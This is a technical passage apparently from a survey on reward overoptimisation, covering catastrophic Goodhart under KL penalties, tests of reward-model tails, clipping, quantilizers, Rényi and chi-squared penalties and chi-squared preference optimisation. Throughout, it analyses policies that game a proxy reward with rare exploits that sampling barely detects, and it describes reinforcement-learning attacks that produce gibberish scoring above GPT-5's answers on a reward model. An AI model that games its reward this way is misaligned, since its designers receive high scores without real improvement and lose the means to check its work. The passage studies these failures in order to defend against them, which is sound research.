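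With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the favoured outputs go from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log( 0.001 / 0.00000001 ) + 0.999 × log( 0.999 / 0.99999999 ) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

The mean error rises by about 20, because errors above the threshold t average 2t in this distribution. With a higher threshold, the policy can produce the same increase while moving less far from the base policy.

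| Threshold t | c | New probability of an error above t | Rise in mean error | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.000027 |

The same construction works for any heavy-tailed error. It requires a KL divergence of at most (c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)). Under a heavy tail, that logarithm eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. For an exponential error with mean 1, the logarithm equals t, and the divergence stays near c, or 10 nats, however high the threshold. Raising that error's mean by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats by any method. For a normal error with standard deviation 1, the same increase takes at least 50 nats.

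If the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the base policy, the mean proxy reward can be made arbitrarily large within any positive KL budget. A KL penalty does not help either, because for every beta, the mean proxy reward minus beta times the KL divergence has no maximum, and the normalising constant Z in the tilting formula is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models. These models write one token at a time, but the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore rescale the probabilities of complete texts as above, then work out the next-token probabilities that give this new distribution. This last step does not change the KL divergence over the whole text.

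### What happens to the true reward

The mean of a light-tailed true reward can barely change at such small distances. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if a reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its mean can rise by at most the order of √KL. The mean of a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation 1 can change by at most √(2 × KL) in either direction, which is 0.145 in the first row of the table and 0.017 in the second.

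This limit doesn't depend on how the error and the true reward are related. If the true reward is light-tailed in both directions, outputs with huge errors are too rare to shift its mean much, even if they are all terrible. The policy therefore ends up with a very high proxy reward but about the same true reward as the base policy. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation failed to improve the true reward.

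If the true reward is heavy-tailed as well, its mean could go to minus infinity, as the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out. A small KL divergence doesn't rule this out for an agent whose rare actions can do almost unlimited damage.

Reading samples is a poor way to detect such a policy. In the first row of the table, for example, 999 of every 1,000 outputs come from the base policy's ordinary range, in their usual proportions.

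The problem also affects simpler forms of optimisation, such as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a heavy tail, much heavier than the true reward's, the mean true reward of the outputs kept approaches the base policy's as the threshold rises. This is because a very high score then almost always comes from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and gives a rough rule for power-law errors. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A high correlation under the base policy therefore gives little reassurance when errors can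 be extreme.

### Whether training would find such a policy

Kwa and colleagues proved that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that it samples. In the example, two million draws from the base policy have a 2 per cent chance of including an error above 10,000. If one did appear, its score would stand out clearly in the training records. But training can reinforce moderate errors first, and these may lead to larger ones.

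With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow without limit, so the true reward could also rise. They are more worried about a hard cap, or a controller like Ziegler and colleagues', which adjusts beta to hit a target divergence. In their toy model, an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it produces an exploit, and how extreme the exploit is. Suppose it produces an exploit with a proxy reward of 1,000,000 once in 1,000 outputs, while ordinary quality adds 2 to the mean proxy reward. To make the exploit more extreme without exceeding the cap, the agent has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Producing exploits 1 per cent less often would lower the mean proxy reward by 10, while abandoning quality altogether would lower it by only 2, so the agent would give up quality first. Kwa and colleagues present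 this informal argument about incentives as likely, not proved.

A real language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so it can write only finitely many texts. Their rewards therefore have a maximum, and a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues instead call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The bound offers little protection, because even if no error in the example could exceed 1,000,000, the policy in the first row of the table would still gain 19.8 while moving 0.0105 nats from the base policy.

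### Testing a reward model's tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a base policy produces.

They examined the scores with a Q-Q plot and the Hill estimator. A Q-Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values a reference distribution would give. Scores with the same shape as the reference form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends it upwards. The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the (k + 1)th highest. For a power-law tail, the estimate settles near a constant as k varies (0.5 for the 1/t² error above). If it keeps drifting, there is no sign of a power law.

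The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The paper gives more weight to the result on Llama's texts because Llama is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. It also treats a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error would stay hidden only if another heavy tail cancelled it out.

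An output that occurs once in a billion samples is very unlikely to appear among sixteen thousand, so the team also searched for high-scoring sequences directly, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged about −0.33. But the probability that Llama would write it was about exp(−1,340). A policy that copied Llama 99 per cent of the time and produced this sequence the other 1 per cent would be 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats from Llama, and its mean reward would rise by only 0.026. For the same number of nats, a policy could produce only the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

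The calculation suggests a simple test for any exploit a designer finds. Under exponential tilting, a single rare output can become common only if its extra reward is at least about beta times its negative log probability, in nats, under the base policy. This sequence would become common only if beta were below about 0.002.

Newer attacks have found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to attack the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The resulting gibberish averaged 43.8 points on 100 test prompts, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 samples scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Sequences of random tokens averaged only −3.4, so testing the model on random sequences would have missed these errors. In another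 version of the attack, texts cut off after 1,792 tokens averaged about 7 points, while the full 2,048 tokens averaged over 30, so an extreme error can appear suddenly as a text gets longer.

The attack doesn't show that a KL penalty would fail, because the team trained without one and didn't measure how improbable the gibberish would be under an ordinary base policy. At 10 nats per token, roughly the rate for the sequence that beat Starling, 2,048 tokens would add about 20,000 nats of KL divergence and score 26 points more than a good answer. Repetitive text may be much more probable, but even at one nat per token, the extra reward would exceed the penalty only if beta were below about 0.013. The result is most worrying for training with a very weak penalty or none.

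Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran a similar attack with a KL penalty. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. As the policy moved away from its base, the score from a second reward model rose and then fell, while the reward in training kept rising. In this set-up, however, the same tokens stood for different text in the policy and in the reward model. Output that was gibberish in the reward model's version could be quite probable under the base policy, so the penalty for it was smaller than it would be in ordinary training.

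The same team reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so to study heavy tails they had to raise the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign. This preserves the proxy's ranking of outputs but exaggerates its extremes. Under a KL penalty, the second model's score again rose and then collapsed. Penalties that weigh large probability ratios more heavily prevented the collapse.

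The term "heavy-tailed" has more than one meaning in published claims about rewards. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, applied a Hill estimator to 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. By a heavy tail, however, they mean that many responses score close to the maximum, which is almost the opposite of a rare, enormous error. Their result does show that the shape of the upper tail can vary a lot from prompt to prompt, which a test on pooled scores would miss.

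### Bounding the reward

The most direct remedy is to cap the proxy reward. A bounded reward is light-tailed, so a small KL budget permits only a small gain. In the power-law example, if the designer clips every error at 100, raising the mean by 10 in the same way takes about 0.6 nats instead of 0.01.

A well-placed ceiling can also remove the proxy's preference for exploits. In the three-answer example, exploits score 3 on the proxy and good answers score 1. If the designer clips the proxy at 1, both get the same score, and good answers remain 100 times as likely as exploits, as they were under the base policy. As beta shrinks toward zero, the mean true reward rises to 0.89, compared with a maximum of 0.113 without clipping. With a ceiling of 2, exploits would still outscore good answers, and a small beta would still produce almost only exploits. The designer therefore has to know roughly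 how high a legitimate score can be.

Clipping must also apply to each output's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the average instead makes the problem worse. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can push the squashed average close to its ceiling while barely diverging from the base policy. After that, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence, so every near-optimal policy has about the same true reward as the base policy.

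Clipping does harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where returns are known to have heavy tails and the designer cares about the extremes. Consider a trade that gains 1 unit 99 per cent of the time and loses 200 units 1 per cent of the time. On average it loses 1.01 units. If the designer clips rewards to between −10 and 10, the 200-unit loss counts as a loss of only 10, so the trade appears to gain 0.89 units on average and the agent learns to make it.

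Catastrophic Goodhart requires only a heavy upper tail, so capping the reward without setting a lower limit would prevent it and still count the loss of 200 in full. The agent would then undervalue rare, very large gains. This is usually a safer mistake, but it is costly for an investor who depends on those gains. Where the reward is only a proxy for the real goal, clipping may do little harm. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

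### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the mean true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as beta falls toward zero.

The tilting formula shows why independence matters so much. The factor exp((true + error)/beta) is the product of exp(true/beta) and exp(error/beta). If the two quantities are independent under the base policy, the tilt acts on each separately. The true reward ends up with the same distribution as if the proxy had no error at all, and the only harm the error does is to use up some of the divergence. (This requires Z to be finite for every beta, as it is for normal distributions but not for exponential ones.)

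The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed, yet earlier experiments with reward models found overoptimisation, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. They explain this by the lack of independence in real errors. Outputs with large errors may tend to be bad, as in the three-answer example, where the true reward collapses although the proxy reward never exceeds 3. They also allow for other explanations, such as heavy tails that their search failed to find.

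Overoptimisation can occur even when the error is light-tailed and the proxy is almost perfect on ordinary outputs. Suppose the proxy reward u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and the true reward is u − 0.1u². The proxy might measure how detailed an answer is, where detail helps only up to a point. The error, 0.1u², is light-tailed, and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.99. Tilting moves the mean of u to 1/beta, which gives a KL divergence of 1/(2 × beta²) nats from the base policy, and changes the mean true reward by 1/beta − 0.1/beta². This gain peaks at 2.5 when beta is 0.2, at 12.5 nats. It returns to zero at 50 nats and then keeps falling without limit.

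Making the proxy unbiased doesn't solve the problem either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2; otherwise the error is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Even so, almost all very high proxy scores come from outputs with mediocre true rewards, because only those have any error. As the selection threshold rises, the mean true reward approaches 1 and never goes beyond it, although the base policy sometimes produces much better outputs. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs, those with true rewards near 1 need the least error to pass the threshold.)

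El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. In it, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heaviest where the true reward is lowest. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives the mean true reward to minus infinity.

Dependence between the error and the true reward is sometimes harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where the two have a joint normal distribution. If the true reward has the larger variance, selecting for a higher proxy reward keeps raising the true reward, whatever its correlation with the error, because the proxy's covariance with the true reward is always positive. If the error has the larger variance, this covariance can be negative, but checking it under the base policy would reveal this.

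If a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when the true reward is close to its minimum of zero, selecting for a high proxy reward drives the true reward toward zero, and does so faster when the tail is less heavy. If the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t², selecting outputs with a proxy reward above 100 gives a mean true reward of about 0.0001, compared with 1 under the base policy. If the probability is 1/t³, the mean is about 0.000001.

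## Choosing how to measure distance from the base policy

A KL budget fails against heavy-tailed error because making a very rare output common increases KL divergence so little. Some other measures of distance increase more in this case, and some even less. The choice of measure also determines the form of the best policy, so it can matter a great deal even when no error is extreme.

### The price of a rare output

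The table applies six measures to two changes in a base policy. The first change raises the probability of a single output from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales the rest down slightly. The second sets the probability of some outputs, which together held half the total, to zero and doubles the probability of the rest. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the amount of probability that moves from some outputs to others. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

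| Distance | One output goes from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | Half of the outputs double, the rest disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Reversed KL, KL(base \|\| policy) | 0.010 nats | infinite |
| KL(policy \|\| base) | 0.082 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 4.6 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 1 |
| Largest probability ratio | 10,000 | 2 |

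An exploit is more likely to need the change in the first column. That change is the smaller of the two under the first three measures and the larger under the last three.

The difference comes from how fast each distance changes as an output becomes more likely. Let z be the ratio policy(x)/base(x). As policy(x) increases, the distance changes at a rate of log z + 1 under KL, 2(z − 1) under chi-squared, −1/z under reversed KL, and 1/2 under total variation (−1/2 if z is below 1). Under a penalty, the best policy sets the probability of each output it uses so that the output's proxy reward equals beta times this rate, plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. For an output that has become a million times as likely, the rate is 13.8 higher than for an unchanged output under KL, and about 2 million higher under chi-squared. Under total variation and reversed KL, it is never more than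 1 higher, however rare the output was originally.

### Total variation and reversed KL

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation is a poor safeguard even when the base policy copies trusted people perfectly. If an agent maximises its proxy reward within such a limit, the only actions it takes more often than the base policy are those with the highest expected proxy reward available. In a one-step task, this is because moving a given amount of probability adds the same distance whichever output receives it, so an agent that gave some to the output with the second-highest proxy reward could score higher by giving it to the top one instead.

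In the three-answer example, the agent would move probability from ordinary answers to exploits. Moving one per cent of the probability lowers the mean true reward from 0.090 to −0.010. No total variation budget above zero raises the mean true reward, although a mild exponential tilt does.

Reversed KL averages over what the base policy does, so it penalises a new policy for abandoning ordinary behaviour but barely for adding new behaviour. If a policy spends one per cent of its time on something the base policy never does, the penalty can be as low as 0.01 nats, whereas it would be infinite in the usual direction.

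Imitation learning, however, controls the KL divergence in the other direction. Its examples come from the trusted policy, so training makes KL(trusted || base) small. The base policy then seldom rules out what trusted people do, but it may still do things they never do. For example, if trusted people never delete a user's files, and the base policy does so one time in a hundred but otherwise matches them, KL(trusted || base) is about 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the base policy has KL(new || base) = 0, but KL(new || trusted) is infinite. Keeping both KL(trusted || base) and KL(new || base) small therefore doesn't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the trusted one.

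### Capping the probability ratio

The strictest approach caps the probability ratio, so that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. The policy with the highest proxy reward under this cap is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. It ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in their original proportions. With q = 1 it matches the base policy, and as q shrinks it approaches always choosing the output with the highest proxy reward among those the base policy might produce.

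MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), summarises Taylor's guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Drawing from the top 10 per cent of actions (q = 0.1) can multiply expected cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. The guarantee holds because quantilizing raises each action's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, so if no action has a negative cost, the expected cost rises by at most the same factor.

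Here "cost" means the harm that the proxy reward leaves out, or proxy reward minus true reward. If it averages k under the base policy, then

mean true reward ≥ mean proxy reward − k/q

In the three-answer example with q = 0.5, the top half of the base policy's answers contains all of the exploits, all of the good answers and some of the ordinary ones. Doubling their probabilities gives 0.002 for exploits, 0.2 for good answers and 0.798 for ordinary answers. Ordinary answers all score the same, so random tie-breaking scales them down evenly. The mean true reward is 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, and the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.045 nats. No KL penalty achieves a mean true reward above 0.113 in this example, and one that moves the policy by the same 0.045 nats gives 0.106.

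At that distance, the KL penalty makes good answers 1.9 times as likely and exploits 8.1 times as likely, whereas the quantilizer doubles the probability of both. The quantilizer's proxy reward is only slightly lower, at 0.206 against 0.211 for the KL penalty. Its guarantee is also exact here. Exploits have a hidden cost of 13 and a base probability of 0.001, so k is 0.013, and 0.206 − 0.013/0.5 = 0.18.

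Lowering q further raises the mean true reward until q = 0.101, where the quantilizer drops all ordinary answers and the mean reaches 0.89. At smaller values of q it starts dropping good answers, and at a q of about 0.012 it does worse than the base policy. A quantilizer doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within its top fraction, so it fails if exploits fill most of that fraction.

A cap also limits the probability of disasters much more tightly than a KL budget of the same nominal size. With q = 0.1, the cap keeps the KL divergence from exceeding log 10, or 2.3 nats, and an event that happens once in a billion times under the base policy can become at most a one-in-100-million event. If the only limit were a KL budget of 2.3 nats, the event's probability could rise to about 13 per cent.

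### Assumptions and objections

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. If the designer knows only the average hidden cost under the base policy, then in the worst case all of that cost falls on the action whose probability the new policy has raised by the largest factor. That factor therefore determines the guarantee, and among policies with the same largest factor, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward.

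The quantilizer's guarantee depends on hidden effects being only harmful. If half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10, the average cost is zero. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 10 on average. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have one, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If costs are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

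*When to use quantilization* argues that the assumption is a poor model of a fully general autonomous agent, because actions can have complicated long-run effects, both good and bad. The assumption may suit narrower tasks, provided that people put everything important either into the reward or into their own behaviour, and that the agent doesn't remove rare, very large benefits that people's behaviour produces without their noticing. The proxy reward must also rise steeply enough within the base policy's ordinary range to justify the factor of 1/q. If it is nearly flat there, imitation is better.

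The guarantee is also relative to the base policy's expected harm. If one in a million of the base policy's actions causes a disaster with a harm of one million, its expected harm per action is 1, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may raise that to 100. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks by choosing a policy for the whole task.

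A different objection is that an agent looking for a good enough action could build a maximiser and let it act. A quantilizer would do this at most 1/q times as often as the base policy. If the base policy imitates people, and people would do it once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in ten million.

The same limit makes quantilizers weak at tasks that the base policy can hardly do. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a program that can solve Sudoku, but not in the way a person would. When it imitates a person filling in the grid, it almost never produces a correct solution. If this base policy succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10,000. A KL budget of 13.8 nats would let the program solve the puzzle every time, but it would also allow an equally rare harmful action, because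 neither distance measures whether an action is good.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with mixed results. Agents that imitated only the human demonstrations scoring highest on a flawed proxy did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy, which learned tricks such as trapping the ball in a pinball game. But in pinball and in a task about driving a car up a hill, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than agents that imitated all the demonstrations. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, with q = 0.01. Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. The agents only approximated quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations, 380 in pinball.

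### Between KL and a cap

Rényi divergence connects KL to the hard cap through a single number, the order alpha. For alpha above 1 it is

D_alpha(policy || base) = 1/(alpha − 1) × log( sum over x of base(x) × ( policy(x) / base(x) )^alpha )

The Rényi divergence of order alpha approaches the KL divergence as alpha falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as alpha grows to infinity. It never decreases as alpha rises, so an upper bound at one order also holds at every lower order.

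Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring outputs, the solution is

policy(x) = base(x) × max( proxy(x) − t, 0 )^( 1/(alpha − 1) ) / Z

where the threshold t depends on the budget and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy drops every output that scores below t and multiplies the others by a power of their score above it. At order 2 the power is 1, so the multiplier grows in a straight line. At very high orders the power is close to zero, all outputs above the threshold get nearly the same multiplier, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. Near order 1 the power is enormous while t falls far below the scores, and together these changes reproduce the exponential tilt.

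The next table gives the form of the best policy under each distance and the highest mean true reward it reaches in the three-answer example when the strength of the limit is chosen perfectly.

| Distance | Multiplier for an output with proxy reward r, up to a constant | Best mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | None: probability moves from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest | 0.090 (no move) |
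| Reversed KL | 1/(m − r), with m above the highest proxy reward | 0.098 |
| KL | exp(r/beta) | 0.113 |
| Rényi of order 2, or chi-squared | r − t, or zero below t | 0.68 |
| Rényi of order 10 | ninth root of r − t, or zero below t | 0.88 |
| Cap on the ratio | the same for everything above a threshold | 0.89 |

These differences are large because the exploits score higher than the good answers and are much rarer. If the highest-scoring answers were the best, a flatter multiplier would only slow the policy's progress towards them.

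For heavy-tailed error, the order needed depends on how heavy the tail is. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

mean error under the policy ≤ ( mean of |error|^p under the base )^(1/p) × exp( D_alpha / p )

with p = alpha/(alpha − 1). This helps only if the average of |error|^p is finite under the base policy. When the probability of an error above t is 1/t², as in the earlier example, that average is finite only for p below 2, so order 2 gives no protection and anything higher does. At order 3, a divergence of 0.1 nats can raise the mean error from 2 to no more than 2.7. Under KL, the same 0.1 nats would allow any increase at all.

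Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for heavy tails that are lighter than a power law, where any order above 1 is enough. Their bound limits how much the proxy reward can be inflated at a fixed budget. It doesn't show that a small budget permits only a small increase, because it includes a constant that remains even when the divergence is zero.

### Training with Rényi penalties

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a chat model with penalties of every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after ordinary training on dialogue. The proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained on human preferences. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the policy's answers to 128 held-out prompts every ten steps, for up to 1,500 steps.

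They created the heavy tails by raising the proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, and also trained on the unaltered scores for comparison. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004, so a few high-scoring answers dominate training.

With rewards raised to the higher powers, the evaluator's score eventually collapsed under KL. Under orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off, and answers with higher proxy rewards kept scoring higher with the evaluator. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards instead of raising them to a power gave the same pattern.

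They also repeated their attack on a reward model, this time using penalties of orders 2 and 4. The heavy tails in this attack come from the reward model's own flaws. The second reward model's score had eventually fallen with the KL penalty, but now it rose together with the targeted reward and then levelled off. The order-4 penalty reduced the extreme rewards the most.

These results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the distance's shape. Zhang and colleagues kept beta at 1 for every order, and because Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, the same beta is a heavier penalty at order 10 than at order 1. A larger beta might have prevented some of the collapse under KL. The evaluators were themselves reward models and may have been flawed too.

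### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Chi-squared divergence has an advantage when the proxy's errors come from limited data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study a designer who has a fixed set of n pairs of base-policy answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred.

A common method in this situation is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It inverts the exponential tilting formula. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal beta × log(policy(x)/base(x)) plus a constant. Every policy therefore implies a reward function, and DPO looks for the policy whose implied rewards best fit the labels. Huang and colleagues modify DPO only by replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together. They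 call the result chi-squared preference optimisation.

They prove that, for any policy one might compare it with, the learned policy's true reward falls short by at most a constant times

√( C × log(number of candidate policies / failure probability) / n )

when beta suits that comparison. Here C is one plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose typical answers are well represented in the data. For the base policy itself, C is 1, so the learned policy can't be much worse than the base policy if n is large. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest C among all candidate policies, including bizarre ones, so it may be worthless when the data leave some behaviour unexplored.

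Like Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, the proof uses chi-squared to limit how much the reward model's error can grow. The average error under the new policy is at most about the typical error under the base policy times √(1 + chi-squared), and a chi-squared penalty can cancel this growth.

The combined penalty also keeps probability ratios much smaller than KL alone does. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest ratio under the combined penalty is at most on the order of 1 + R/beta, compared with exp(R/beta) under KL alone. For R = 1 and beta = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

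Huang and colleagues construct an example where the choice of distance measure decides the outcome. One safe answer makes up half of the base policy's output and has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a base probability of 1/(2n), one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. All remaining answers have a true reward of 0. The data may well contain neither rare answer, so the learner can confuse them and assign a reward of 1 to the worthless one.

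With n = 1,000 and beta = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless answer 96 per cent of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.02. The policy with the combined penalty gives it 0.5 per cent of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.497. A larger beta would stop the KL-penalised policy from favouring this answer, but the policy would then give more of the base policy's other worthless answers, so its mean true reward is about 0.470 even at the best beta. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version of this example, no beta works well for DPO.

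They also show that DPO still fails on this kind of problem after adding an imitation term, which rewards the policy for continuing to give the base policy's answers a high probability. Earlier guarantees for that remedy assumed a convex set of candidate policies, in which any blend of two candidates is also a candidate. Language models of a fixed design don't satisfy that assumption.

Even with this guarantee, the policy misses excellent answers that the base policy hardly ever produces, because the data isn't enough to distinguish them from worthless ones. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best beta depends on quantities that the designer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from data. A cruder choice of beta works for all comparisons at once but makes the shortfall grow with C instead of √C. The guarantee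 also requires that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty, and that people's choices follow a standard model in which each answer has a single underlying score. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this form for preferences without such scores. The theorem also treats the scores behind people's choices as the true reward, so it offers no protection if people consistently prefer the wrong answers.

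In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with a model of about a billion parameters, GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline.

| Beta | Passes through the data | Wins, chi-squared method | Wins, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues found a large advantage only when the penalty was weak or training went on too long. The method seems to reduce the harm from poorly chosen settings without much improving the best result. It also kept the policy closer to the base in KL for the same beta, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, as with the Rényi experiments.

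### What speaks for KL

The main practical advantage of KL is that it adds up over steps. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, and at each one its probabilities have a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 from the base policy's, which is about 0.05 nats of KL. The KL divergence over the whole text is about 5 nats. For chi-squared, one plus the divergence multiplies from step to step, so the total is 1.1^100 − 1, or about 13,800. For 200 tokens, KL doubles to 10 nats, while chi-squared rises to about 190 million. The largest probability ratio also multiplies from step to step. A limit on either of these two measures that looks reasonable for a short answer can therefore rule out almost any change to a long one.

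Additivity also makes KL easy to train with. At every token, the algorithm can subtract from the reward beta times the log ratio of two probabilities that the models compute anyway. The other Rényi divergences don't split into a sum of per-token penalties.

They are also harder to estimate from samples. In the earlier example, where the policy produces a one-in-a-million output one time in a hundred, a sample of 50 outputs has a 61 per cent chance of missing that output. The estimated KL divergence is then too low by 0.09 nats, and the estimated chi-squared divergence is near zero when the real value is 100. If the output appears once, the chi-squared estimate jumps to about 200. A designer who used such estimates to enforce a chi-squared limit would usually see no problem.

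A quantilizer avoids this estimation problem when the task is to produce a single output. The designer can draw many outputs from the base policy, rank them by proxy reward, and pick one at random from the top fraction q, without training a new policy. The number of draws must grow in proportion to 1/q, so this takes little compute for q = 0.1 but is impractical for q = 0.000001.

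## Applying the limit to tasks with many steps

An insulin pump or a self-driving car makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Two policies that would choose nearly the same action in any given situation can therefore end up in very different situations. A limit can apply to how much the new policy's actions differ from the base policy's at each step, to the sum of those differences, or to how much the situations the two policies reach differ.

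### Adding up the divergence over an episode

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish. As with the tokens of a text, its KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. This is the *chain rule*:

KL of the whole episode = expected sum over steps t of KL( policy(· | s_t) || base(· | s_t) )

Here s_t is the situation, or *state*, at step t, and the average is over the states the new policy reaches. The environment's responses add nothing to the sum because their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio.

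If a language model diverges from its base policy by 0.02 nats per token, it diverges by 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer. That is enough for the model to always produce an answer that the base policy writes once in 485 million attempts.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the divergence summed over all steps cannot control the largest divergence at a single step. Suppose two policies differ by 1 nat in a situation that arises in one episode in 1,000, and agree everywhere else. The divergence over the whole episode is only 0.001 nats.

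Discounting also changes the total penalty. Many algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by gamma^t, where gamma is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalising divergence state by state is equivalent to penalising it over the whole episode when gamma is exactly 1. If gamma is 0.99 and the algorithm discounts the penalty too, a divergence at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent of its size.

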